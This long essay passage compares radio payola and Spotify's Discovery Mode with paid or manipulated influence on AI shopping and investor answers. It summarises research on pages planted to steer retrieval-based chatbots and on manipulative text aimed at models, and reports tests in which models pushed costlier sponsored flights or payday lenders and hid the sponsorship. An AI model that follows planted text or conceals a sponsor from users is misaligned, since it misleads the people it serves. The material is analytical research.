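chance of success = chance that the system retrieves the page × chance that the text works once retrieved

If a method works 24% of the time when the system retrieves the page, and the system retrieves it for one question in ten, the method succeeds for 2.4% of questions. Even after retrieval, the model may leave out much of what a page says. In the Fudan University test, Qwen often cited the articles about an invented product but hardly ever repeated their details.

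Some sellers may not find it hard to get their text retrieved. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, collected search results for 225 products in 15 categories and found that in over half of searches, the first result was on a forum, blog or similar site where almost anyone can post. They then replaced the main real brand in some of the saved pages with an invented one. When they altered the top three pages, the 12 models they tested recommended the invented brand between 13.3% and 73.8% of the time. When they altered only the first page, the two weakest models still recommended it 27% of the time, but altering a single page lower down had almost no effect.

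Models did worst on subjects where they had learned few brands. The invented brand appeared in 82% of answers about restaurants and other dining, but only 23% of those about phones and computers.

A single test result is a poor guide to a model's safety, as comparing this test with Chen and colleagues' shows. The planted pages in Chen and colleagues' test never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet the model recommended Luo and Chen's invented brands 49.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model in Chen and colleagues' test, at 31.4%, and the least vulnerable in Luo and Chen's, at 13.3%. The tests differed in language, subject and method, any of which could explain the reversal.

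Researchers also tend to access models through an API, the connection companies provide for software developers, while shoppers use the chatbot. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions to the API and chatbot versions of ChatGPT and Gemini a fraction of a second apart. On average, ChatGPT's two versions shared only 12.0% of their source websites, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. Some of this difference is probably the usual variation between answers, but a page that an API retrieves may never reach chatbot users.

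Live systems do recommend some invented products. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions that ChatGPT suggested a researcher's made-up deodorant brand ahead of real products. Like the Apollo-9 wristband, this case shows that a live system can fail, but not how often.

The models in the manipulation experiments are also older than the leading companies' current flagships. The newest include Claude Opus 4.7, which recommended Luo and Chen's invented brands 47.6% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which endorsed 25.8% of Chen and colleagues' planted claims. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to manipulate. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brands about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and two models that Luo and Chen tested with and without step-by-step reasoning did worse with it.

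### No one took the money

Payola investigators could follow payments, and Spitzer's office found radio stations' own records of them. A seller who puts text aimed at the model on its own page pays no one, so investigators have no invoice to find and no recipient who might confess under subpoena. A duty to disclose payments wouldn't cover this text either.

Text that goes straight to the model also doesn't have to get past a curator with a reputation to protect. People who run playlists lose followers if they add too many bad songs, so they have a reason to turn some money down. If an AI recommendation turns out badly, the user may blame the AI company, which never agreed to promote the product and may not know that anyone tried to influence its system. Concern for its own reputation restrains a seller somewhat, but not if it can start again under a new brand.

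Playlist brokers charge a fee, which at least discourages sellers who expect little return, but no one charges sellers for aiming text at a model. The best method in Nimase and colleagues' comparison needed about 74 rankings from the target model for each product, which a seller can get for very little money. If rival sellers do the same, much of the advantage may disappear.

A false claim on a product page is evidence that anyone can read, usually under the seller's name, whereas a bribed disc jockey's programme sounded like any other. An investigator can check whether a chair holds the weight the seller claims, or whether the customer in a review exists. These checks won't help when every statement on the page is true and the seller has only chosen the wording most likely to get a particular model to recommend the product.

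## When the gatekeeper sells preference itself

Playlist brokers and GEO agencies make money by influencing rankings that Spotify and the AI companies control. Those companies get none of that money, so they have a reason to sell preference themselves. Spotify already does this through Discovery Mode, which gives a song more weight in recommendations in return for a lower royalty.

AI companies mostly sell advertisements that appear next to their models' answers, and OpenAI has promised not to take money for the answers themselves. No one has shown that it has broken this promise. But experiments show that many models will favour a sponsor if the company running them suggests it, and that most users don't notice.

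### How Discovery Mode works

Discovery Mode affects songs that Spotify's software picks for each listener. It has four steps:

1. A label or an artist's team selects a song. The song must be at least 30 days old and have had a Radio or Autoplay stream in the past week, according to *Spotify Discovery Mode*, a guide for labels.
2. Spotify adds the selection as a signal to the software. The signal makes a recommendation more likely but doesn't guarantee one, as the music distributor LANDR explains in LANDR's *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?*
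3. The signal counts only in certain personalised sessions. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists Radio, Autoplay (which keeps music playing after a listener's own selection ends) and several kinds of personal mix.
4. Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from all the song's streams in those sessions. It takes no commission on streams elsewhere.

The artist pays nothing in advance, but the commission also applies to streams that the song would have had anyway. An enrolled song earns 70% of its usual royalties in these sessions, so it needs about 1.43 times as many streams there (1 ÷ 0.7) to earn the same amount. A song with 10,000 such streams a month would need about 14,300. It would need fewer if new listeners saved the song and played it elsewhere at the full royalty.

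Accounts differ on how much Discovery Mode changes what people hear. A distributor's guide, *What is Spotify Discovery Mode*, says that it only moves a song higher in a list where it already belonged. In *Spotify Opens Up ‘Discovery Mode’ Wide Enabling Artists To Get More Listeners*, the musician Ari Herstand describes it as inserting songs into other artists' radio stations. The difference may be small in practice, because someone who turns Autoplay off after ten songs will never hear the fortieth. For that listener, moving a song from fortieth place to fifth has the same effect as adding it.

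### Why artists might accept a bad deal

Critics call Discovery Mode reverse payola, and they have a good argument even if every artist joins voluntarily. In this invented example, two songs compete for 1,000 Autoplay streams. Each gets 500 if both enrol or neither does, but if only one enrols, it gets 800. The table shows what one song's owner earns, counted in streams at the full royalty.

| | The other song stays out | The other song enrols |
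|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 500 | 200 |
| Enrol | 560 | 350 |

Each owner does better by enrolling, whatever the other does. But if both enrol, each earns 350 instead of 500, neither gains any listeners, and Spotify keeps the royalties on the equivalent of 300 streams. Whether artists face this trap depends on the size of the boost. A song whose streams rise by less than 43% would do better to stay out, unless it also gains plays elsewhere.

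In a June 2021 letter to Representatives Nadler and Johnson, Spotify defended the programme as the latest in a series of tools for artists, including the free form for pitching songs to editors (Spotify, 2021). Its marketing page, *Discovery Mode*, adds that artists at any stage of their careers can take part because there is no upfront cost.

Discovery Mode has no upfront cost, which is an advantage over a $450 playlist campaign that may produce almost nothing. But Spotify lists 25,000 monthly listeners among the requirements and says the programme works best for artists with at least that many. A new artist with fewer may still have to pay an outside curator.

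Spotify is open with artists about the exchange, but the playlists give listeners less information. They are labeled "Made for" and the listener's name, so listeners can tell that the selection is personal, but not that some songs got extra weight in exchange for a lower royalty.

### What AI companies sell

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the Free tier and the low-cost Go tier. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

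This business is still small for a service of ChatGPT's size. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports annualized revenue of $1 billion from it in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, so OpenAI has good reason to look for more profitable formats.

OpenAI has already tried several kinds of advertisement. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an advertisement start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it introduced picture advertisements, including some that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

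Other companies sell advertising around AI answers too. Google extended its advertising to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft started earlier. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported in *GenAI Advertising* that its Bing chatbot already showed advertisements and that its Copilot assistant used people's chat histories to personalise them.

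Advertisers can pay to show shoppers suggested questions, called sponsored prompts. These can influence a shopper even if the answers are honest. Someone who clicks on "How does this chair support the lower back?" is no longer asking which chair is best. An assistant could have the same effect by choosing its own questions to suit a sponsor. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this possibility, but its test was synthetic, with no human shoppers or real advertisers, so it can't show how often this happens.

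### Promises of independent answers

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI made an unusually clear promise: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also said it would always label ads and separate them visually from the answer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in January that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

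OpenAI also says it runs the two systems separately. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). An auction then helps decide which ads to show (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). Advertisers can also bid through software from the outside firms Magnite and PubMatic (The Information, *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*).

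This design makes the promise easier to keep, but it is also meant to stop faults in the advertising system from delaying answers. It doesn't determine how OpenAI trains the model that writes those answers. A company could keep advertisers out of the answers and still train its model to write ones that lead people to click on the advertisements below.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside audit which found that ChatGPT shows its advertisements below the response, separate from the generated text. An audit of the layout can't show whether advertisers affect the wording of the answer.

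Pouryousef and colleagues know of no other audit of advertisements in a working chatbot. OpenAI's promise and their audit apply only to ChatGPT, so neither is evidence about Google, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. Amazon has an especially strong conflict of interest, because its chatbot, Rufus, helps people choose products in a shop where Amazon already sells places in the search results.

Promises and labels can also weaken over time. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that the industry once called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". According to the blog post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, Google used to put its search advertisements on a coloured background, which eventually faded to white.

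### What models do when a company asks them to favour a sponsor

An AI company's promise may not cover other businesses that use its models. A travel site, for example, can run an assistant on a model from OpenAI or Google and write the assistant's instructions itself. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when those instructions favour a sponsor.

They identified seven situations in which the company's interests conflict with the user's. A model might:

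- recommend a more expensive sponsored product over an equivalent one;
- interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsor's product;
- describe the sponsor's product in more flattering terms;
- leave out the fact that a company paid for the recommendation;
- leave out a flaw, such as a high price;
- recommend a paid service for a task the model can do itself;
- recommend a harmful service.

In the main test, 23 models worked as booking assistants for a site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour those airlines. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

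| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when suggesting a sponsored flight unasked | Recommended a sponsored payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The middle column comes from a test in which the customer had already asked to book a different airline. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight anyway in 88% of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time.

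A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the expensive flight and almost never recommended a payday lender to someone in financial trouble. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship. A company that tested only which product its model recommends would miss this lack of disclosure.

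Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in the models' answers. The models favoured sponsors through what they recommended, emphasised or left out, so checking their answers for factual errors wouldn't reveal the bias. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor.

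Instructions to put the customer first helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when Wu and colleagues told them to consider only the customer's interests. Such an instruction may backfire, so a company would have to test it on the model it uses.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 100 trials. That count came from a keyword search, which would have counted a warning against such a loan as promotion, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare.

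The replication also shows how easily a scoring failure can distort such percentages. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that scored the answers ran out of space before producing a score, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. The original results implied about 65% for a comparable model.

Users in the flight test could protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. This cut the open models' rate from 46.9% to 1.0% and the OpenAI models' rate from 53% to zero. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify. The request may work less well for products that differ in many ways, and shoppers have to suspect a problem before they would think to make it.

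### What users notice

Most people in the experiments did not suspect advertising. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 people, who thought they were assessing its personality. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

About half of the people in the labelled group said they hadn't noticed the link, and at most four clicked on it. Many participants saw that the chatbot mentioned brands but took this for ordinary advice. One said "it was just giving suggestions".

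Participants in Tang and colleagues' study gave GPT-4o, the newer of the two models tested, its highest ratings for helpfulness and credibility when it included unlabelled advertisements. People trusted the chatbot less when it labelled them. Each combination of model and advertising had about 30 participants, so small differences in the ratings may be chance. If the pattern is real, a company has the same temptation to hide advertising as a radio station that took payola, because disclosure makes the audience trust it less.

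Salvi and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each person chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Average accuracy in spotting promoted books |
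|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column measures how many of the books that people named as promoted really were. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

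In a chat, wording mattered far more than order. Listing sponsored books first in the chatbot increased their share by only 4.4 percentage points compared with the search page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Persuasion added another 34.4 points. An AI company that sold preference could sell the way its model describes a product and its competitors, which is more powerful than the higher place in a queue that Discovery Mode sells.

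The models often promoted a sponsored book by making the others sound worse. They added warnings to descriptions of unsponsored books or kept those descriptions short and flat. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in the conversations where the models used these tactics most, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics.

The labels and warning seemed to reduce the share of people choosing a sponsored book only slightly, by 5.7 points. That estimate is uncertain because, by a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise, and because the labelled version ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Labels may help somewhat, but even with them, over half of the participants chose a sponsored book.

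This result bears most directly on Sponsored Agents. Someone who clicks an ad and talks to a sponsor's agent has been given clear notice, as the labelled group was, but may still find the agent persuasive. The experiment involved cheap books and a single session, and participants weren't spending their own money. People buying an office chair might compare prices more carefully.

### Can a commission work like Discovery Mode?

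A company could favour certain sellers without selling advertisements. If it handles purchases inside the chatbot, it can charge sellers a fee on each sale. The groundwork for such purchases already exists, and *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Instant Buy from the AI search company Perplexity.

A fee doesn't have to affect recommendations. It does so only if the system takes account of what the company would earn:

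expected fee = chance of a purchase × price × commission rate

Suppose every seller pays the company a fee of 5% of the sale price. A $400 office chair would bring in $20 and a $200 chair $10. A system that ranked chairs by expected fee would recommend the expensive one unless the shopper was more than twice as likely to buy the cheaper one. The fee would therefore favour expensive products even though every seller paid the same rate.

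It would work like a version of Discovery Mode in which sellers choose their own rate. The maker of the $200 chair could offer 12%, or $24 a sale, and overtake its rival without improving the chair. As with songs, all the sellers might end up paying more for the same exposure. Unlike artists on Spotify, they could also raise their prices to cover the fee.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models respond to the size of a commission. They told the models the customer's wealth and a commission rate of 1%, 10% or 20%, then fitted this equation:

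log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (other flight's price − sponsored flight's price) ÷ customer's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored flight's price

Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to the customer's money, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's commission. Most models responded to the customer's money, but the effect of commission was inconsistent. γ was 0.35 for GPT-5.1, close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, and negative for Grok 4.1 Fast when it reasoned first.

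Some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more. Even so, telling a model the commission rate seems an unreliable way to sell preference. A company that wanted to sell preference would probably put the commission into the software that selects products before the model sees them, much as Spotify gives its software a signal. Nothing in the model's instructions would then reveal the commission.

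### Commissions in the tools that agents use

The clearest evidence of commissions in working AI products comes from the tools that AI agents use, rather than from the chatbots themselves. Agents often use other companies' tools, for instance to search a shop's catalogue. Many of these tools connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and their results go into the text that the model reads before it answers.

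In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP services. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%, and 226 returned advertisements when tested. The true number is probably higher, because they couldn't see inside services that require a login.

Advertising is rare in these tools and seldom clearly labelled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements had an explicit sponsored label. Most of the advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues could trace to a tool's operator were unlabelled affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys. The advertisements changed when a question showed that the user wanted to buy something, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same.

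An affiliate link doesn't prove that the commission influenced the choice of product, because the operator may have chosen the product honestly and added the link afterwards. Pouryousef and colleagues also didn't measure how often models passed the advertisements on to users, with or without the label.

Promises like OpenAI's do not cover recommendations that come from these tools. An AI company could refuse all payment for its answers and still repeat a tool's recommendation that earns someone else a commission. The tool's operator is then a third-party placer, like the curator of a small playlist, and the AI company may not know about the arrangement.

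The fourth prediction remains unconfirmed for the AI companies themselves. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, no one had yet deployed advertising within the text of a model's responses. OpenAI has since introduced advertisements, which it says are separate from ChatGPT's answers.

It is also early to expect confirmation. Spotify launched in 2008 and didn't announce Discovery Mode until 2020, while ChatGPT has carried advertisements for less than a year. If an AI company starts selling preference, it may well begin with something that looks harmless, such as a lower fee for sellers who offer free returns or a small boost for those who let customers pay inside the chat. Outsiders could look for this by asking the same shopping questions before and after a seller joins such a programme, and checking whether the seller's products move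 up in the recommendations while those of similar sellers don't move.

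## Who is harmed by paid ranking of songs and of products

A product can be the best choice even if its maker paid for the recommendation. Economists have defended payola since 1979, partly because listeners can tell for themselves whether they like a song. But someone who asks an AI system what to buy often has to pay for the product before finding out whether it is good, and buyers of some products never find out.

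### Payment as a price for airtime

The classic defence of payola comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who treated it as a price in *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (1979). A station that plays a song is advertising a record, and it can't play every song, so record companies bid for airtime. Coase then argued, as Sidak and Kronemyer summarise in *The “New Payola” and the American Record Industry*, that a record company with a limited budget has no reason to promote bad music when it could promote good music.

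Competition should also limit bad choices, because a station that takes money to play songs people dislike will lose listeners to other stations. Buccafusco and García accept this part of Coase's argument and add that a listener can change playlists with almost no effort.

Coase also warned that a ban on payola "may result in worse record programs", because stations would then choose whichever songs brought in the most advertising money rather than choosing on merit (quoted in Wright, 2006, *Why Spitzer's Payola Attacks Will Harm Consumers*).

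Reidel (2010), in *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement*, illustrates this with an imaginary town that has one radio station, one advertiser (McDonald's) and two listeners. The station has time for one song, either Taylor Swift's "Fearless" or Barbra Streisand's "Evergreen". The listeners together value "Evergreen" at $16 and "Fearless" at $15. But "Fearless" attracts people who buy burgers, so McDonald's will pay $10 to advertise beside it and nothing for "Evergreen". The station therefore plays "Fearless" when there is no payola. If payola were allowed, Streisand could offer up to $25, while Swift and McDonald's together could offer only $16, so the station would play "Evergreen", the song the listeners prefer.

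Payola helps the listeners in Reidel's example only because the most profitable song to promote is also the one they prefer. If they valued "Fearless" at $20, Streisand would still win the bidding and they would get the song they liked less.

### Why a bad song does little harm

Buccafusco and García imagine that the TikTok star Charli D'Amelio takes money to dance to a song while showing off a $75 nail polish kit. If 0.01% of her 103 million followers buy the kit because they think she sincerely likes it, and it chips after a day, about 10,000 people have wasted some $750,000. Her followers have heard much of the song by the end of the video, so anyone who dislikes it has lost a few minutes at most.

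Economists usually distinguish search goods, whose quality people can judge before buying, from experience goods, which they can judge only after using them. Buccafusco and García say that streamed songs are "virtually" search goods, because listeners can try them so easily.

They also argue that payola gives unknown artists a chance. Their analogy is a selective school that has always chosen its pupils by a secret formula favouring well-connected families. Suppose the school starts to fill 10% of its places by lottery, selling unlimited cheap tickets. Wealthy parents may buy a lot of tickets, but they can't buy them all. Some won't buy any, either because their children will probably get in anyway or because they would find it embarrassing. So some poorer children who would otherwise have had no chance get in.

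The major record labels are the well-connected sellers in music. In the data that Buccafusco and García cite, independent releases made up almost half of the songs but only about a quarter of the streams on Spotify's top playlists. The majors can't buy up all the paid promotion, because almost anyone can start a playlist or dance to a song on TikTok.

Buccafusco and García admit that they cannot test this model, because people keep payola secret. The limited evidence is mixed. The Regulatory Review's *Preventing Payola in the Music Industry* describes research by Adam Rennhoff of Middle Tennessee State University, who contends that banning payola may give smaller labels more access to radio. That counts against the lottery argument. But he also contends that effective bans can reduce the variety of music on air and total record sales, which supports Coase.

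### Deception, lost trust and deep pockets

Spitzer accused the record labels of deceiving the public about which music was the "best" and "most popular". Wright answers that deception is a reason to enforce disclosure, not to ban payment. Buccafusco and García doubt that the deception harms listeners much. They recall being devastated to learn that the pop duo Milli Vanilli hadn't sung on their own records, but they enjoyed the songs as much as before.

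They also argue that a tastemaker can't really mislead people about what is popular, since choosing a song helps make it popular. They cite Salganik and Watts's experiment as support, but total downloads fell under the false ranking, which suggests that some participants missed music they would have liked.

Secret payments can also harm people who never take them. Buccafusco and García discuss the legal scholar Ellen Goodman's concern that such payments weaken audiences' trust in all tastemakers, including honest ones. They expect this harm to be small in music. It could be larger with AI answers because people ask the same system about songs, mattresses and medicines. Someone who learns that it repeated a paid restaurant tip may ignore its sound advice about a drug.

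Payment also favours those with the most money. A critic of YouTube's paid views complained that success had come to depend on "who spends more". The lottery argument is a partial answer, since a small label may prefer an expensive chance to no chance. Coase observed that music companies had supported bans on payola since the 1890s, partly to cut advertising costs and to make it harder for newcomers to reach the public. That is a good reason to distrust their motives, but it doesn't show that listeners gain from payola.

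### A song, a mattress and a medical supplement

The defence of payola weakens as products become harder to judge. It is weakest for credence goods, whose quality buyers can hardly ever judge, even after using them.

| Product | Kind of good | When the buyer can judge it | Cost of a bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Nearly a search good | On hearing it | A few minutes |
| Mattress | Experience good | After sleeping on it for a while | The price, or the trouble of returning it |
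| Medical supplement | Credence good | Hardly ever | The price, perhaps every month, and possibly the buyer's health |

Someone who takes a supplement for a month and feels better can't tell whether it worked or whether they would have recovered anyway. If they feel no different, they may think they would have felt worse without it. Competition between AI companies offers little protection, because people have no reason to leave a system whose bad advice they haven't noticed. Even if they do notice, switching may not help, since one planted article can influence several systems.

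Even buyers who know that recommendations are biased may follow them. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz, 2025) models a company that sells an experience good to people with different tastes and tells each person whether to buy it. Under certain conditions, the company profits by recommending the product to some people who would be better off without it. The same can happen when a separate intermediary makes the recommendations.

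Suppose, for example, that a system recommends a mattress to ten people, and all of them buy it. Eight gain $100 each from the purchase, and the other two, whom the mattress doesn't suit, lose $50 each. A buyer who knows these odds but not which group they are in gains $70 on average, so it makes sense to follow the advice. The seller profits from all ten sales, including the two that harm the buyer.

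AI recommenders can also make search goods harder to judge. A shopper can look up the seat height of an office chair, but may never do so if an AI agent chooses and buys the chair.

### When the worse product wins the bidding

Coase's argument assumes that the seller with most to gain from promotion is likely to have a good product. To see when this fails, suppose that two sellers bid for the same place in a recommendation. The most that each can afford to pay per showing is:

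highest bid = share of people who buy × profit per sale

A good product earns its seller $10 a sale and a poor one earns $40, perhaps because the poor one is cheap to make. If buyers can't judge quality, 10% of the people who see either product buy it. The good product's seller can then bid up to $1 for each person shown the product and the poor one's seller up to $4, so the poor product wins the placement. If buyers can judge quality and only 1% of them buy the poor product, its seller can bid no more than $0.40, and the good product wins.

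At these profits, the poor product's seller is outbid only if the product sells less than a quarter as well as the good one. Slightly suspicious buyers won't change the result. If 5% of them buy the poor product, its seller can still bid $2.

Repeat custom and returns can help the good product:

| Situation | Good product's highest bid | Poor product's highest bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't judge, and each buys once | $1.00 | $4.00 | Poor |
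| Buyers can judge before they buy | $1.00 | $0.40 | Good |
| Buyers can judge after use, and buy the good one five times | $5.00 | $4.00 | Good |
| 40% of buyers return the poor one, and each return costs its seller $40 | $1.00 | $0.80 | Good |
| Buyers can never judge, and buy either one 12 times | $12.00 | $48.00 | Poor |

Repeat purchases protect people who buy coffee, because they soon learn which brand they like. They protect mattress buyers less, because few will need another for years, so these buyers depend more on returns. Returns offer weak protection if they cost the seller nothing beyond the lost sale. In that case, more than three-quarters of buyers would have to return the poor mattress before the seller of the good one could outbid its seller.

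Repeat purchases make the problem worse for supplements. People who can't tell that a supplement doesn't work may keep buying it, so its seller can afford to bid even more for the first sale.

### What mistrust costs an AI company

If people start to mistrust the recommender, they may buy less of everything it suggests. If sales of both products halved, the most each seller would bid would fall to $0.50 and $2, and the poor product would still win. Mistrust helps buyers only if it makes the AI company choose more carefully.

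If the AI company itself sold the placement, it could earn up to $3 more per showing from the poor product than from the good one. Since one showing in ten leads to a sale, that is up to $30 per buyer of the poor product. The company would lose money on the deal only if it lost more than $30 in future business per buyer. ChatGPT's advertising brings in less than $1 a year per weekly user, so losing a free user might cost much less than $30, though losing a subscriber could cost more.

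An AI company that refuses payment can still lose users' trust because sellers pay someone else. If a seller pays for a place in a "best mattress" list and an AI system repeats the list, the publisher keeps the fee and may lose little, because the user may never have visited its site.

### When every seller manipulates

Sellers can also harm one another. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) created web pages for four fictitious products and asked Bing's chatbot and the AI search engine Perplexity to recommend one. They then added manipulative text aimed at the model to an increasing number of the pages. Each seller could gain by adding such text, no matter how many others already had. But when all of them did, the systems recommended every product less often than when none did.

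This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off. Discovery Mode can put artists in a similar position. But Spotify keeps the royalties that artists give up, whereas nobody gained the recommendations that these sellers lost.

A test of news tools gave a similar result. The model Claude 3 Opus normally chose a tool advertised as offering balanced news from several providers. A single-source tool could manipulate Claude into choosing it instead. When several tools used manipulation, Claude went back to the balanced tool or chose none.

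Honest rewriting seems to do less damage. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave a model up to ten product descriptions, asked it to recommend five, and varied how many sellers had improved their text. The first sellers to do so gained the most, and the average gain fell towards zero as the rest did the same. This is partly because they measured rank, where one product can rise only if another falls. Nestaas and colleagues instead measured how often a system recommended each product, and those rates can all fall together.

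Even if nobody loses rank, sellers have paid for rewriting that leaves them where they started, and they may then pay for something better. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read competitors' pages and choose among 32,768 combinations of 15 rewriting methods. In a test with five competing pages and no other optimised text, it raised one page's share of the answer from about 20% to 33%, compared with 23% for the best single method. It also lost its advantage more slowly than the other approaches as more competitors optimised their pages.

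Buyers suffer if competition among sellers fills pages with false claims. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated five rounds in which a seller rewrote its pages and an AI platform adjusted its defences. The platform warned its model about manipulation, but the rewritten pages still accumulated unsupported claims, and the answers became less useful than they were without any rewriting. Xu and colleagues also show mathematically why a platform may choose a weak defence. If useful pages share the attention-seeking style of bad ones, penalising that style demotes the useful pages too.

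The outcome was better when the simulated platform rewarded rewrites for making checkable facts more prominent. A page about earbuds earned credit for mentioning their battery life and weight, but none for calling them "industry-leading". Answer quality improved only slightly. An AI judge scored the answers 0.520 out of 1, compared with 0.506 under the warning alone. The platform checked each rewrite against the seller's original page, so a lie already on that page could earn credit.

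These experiments don't show that sellers on the open web will end up in the same trap, a point the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) makes about Nestaas and colleagues' results. The survey also mentions research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which players can cooperate under some conditions. Sellers who expect to compete for years might hold back if they could punish anyone who cheated. But they would first have to identify the cheaters, which is difficult when the text can be invisible to people and a seller can return under a new brand.

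### How misled investors lose money

Companies can use the same methods to influence people who buy their shares. According to a GEO executive cited by Caixin Global in 2026, listed companies and their public relations firms meet with GEO vendors before earnings announcements. The vendors find out how AI systems answer questions investors are likely to ask, write articles that support the company's preferred story, and publish them where the systems will find them. The service costs about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) a quarter.

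The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI system about the earnings will see the company's version. Caixin's report doesn't show that the vendors keep this promise or that any share price moved as a result. But the service could be worth buying even if it rarely worked. The 50,000 yuan fee is 0.005% of the value of a company worth 1 billion yuan, so a share price rise of more than 0.005% would be worth more to its shareholders than the fee.

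An investor can check a company's profits in its official filings, just as a shopper can check a chair's dimensions. People are harmed when they rely on a misleading AI summary instead. Investors who buy at an inflated price lose money when the truth comes out, while those who sold to them gain. If enough people act on misleading summaries to move the price, they can also harm investors who never used AI.

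Caixin also reports that companies use these services to suppress bad news and to plant damaging information about competitors. A record label can pay to have its own song played more often, but it can't use a playlist to tell listeners that a rival's song is bad.

### Does GEO help small sellers?

Nestaas and colleagues concluded that manipulation can let unknown companies compete with reputable brands that rank much higher in ordinary search. This resembles the lottery argument, except that the method works whether or not the unknown company's product is any good.

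Honest rewriting helped much less in Puerto and colleagues' tests. On Amazon products, the most effective method, adding a summary at the top of the description, raised a product by only 0.36 places on average. Putting the same description first among the documents the model read raised the product by 2.77 places. A new shop can easily write a summary but may need years to earn a high search rank. These tests used GPT-4o mini, and none of the rewriting methods helped with Claude 3.5 Haiku, so newer models may respond differently.

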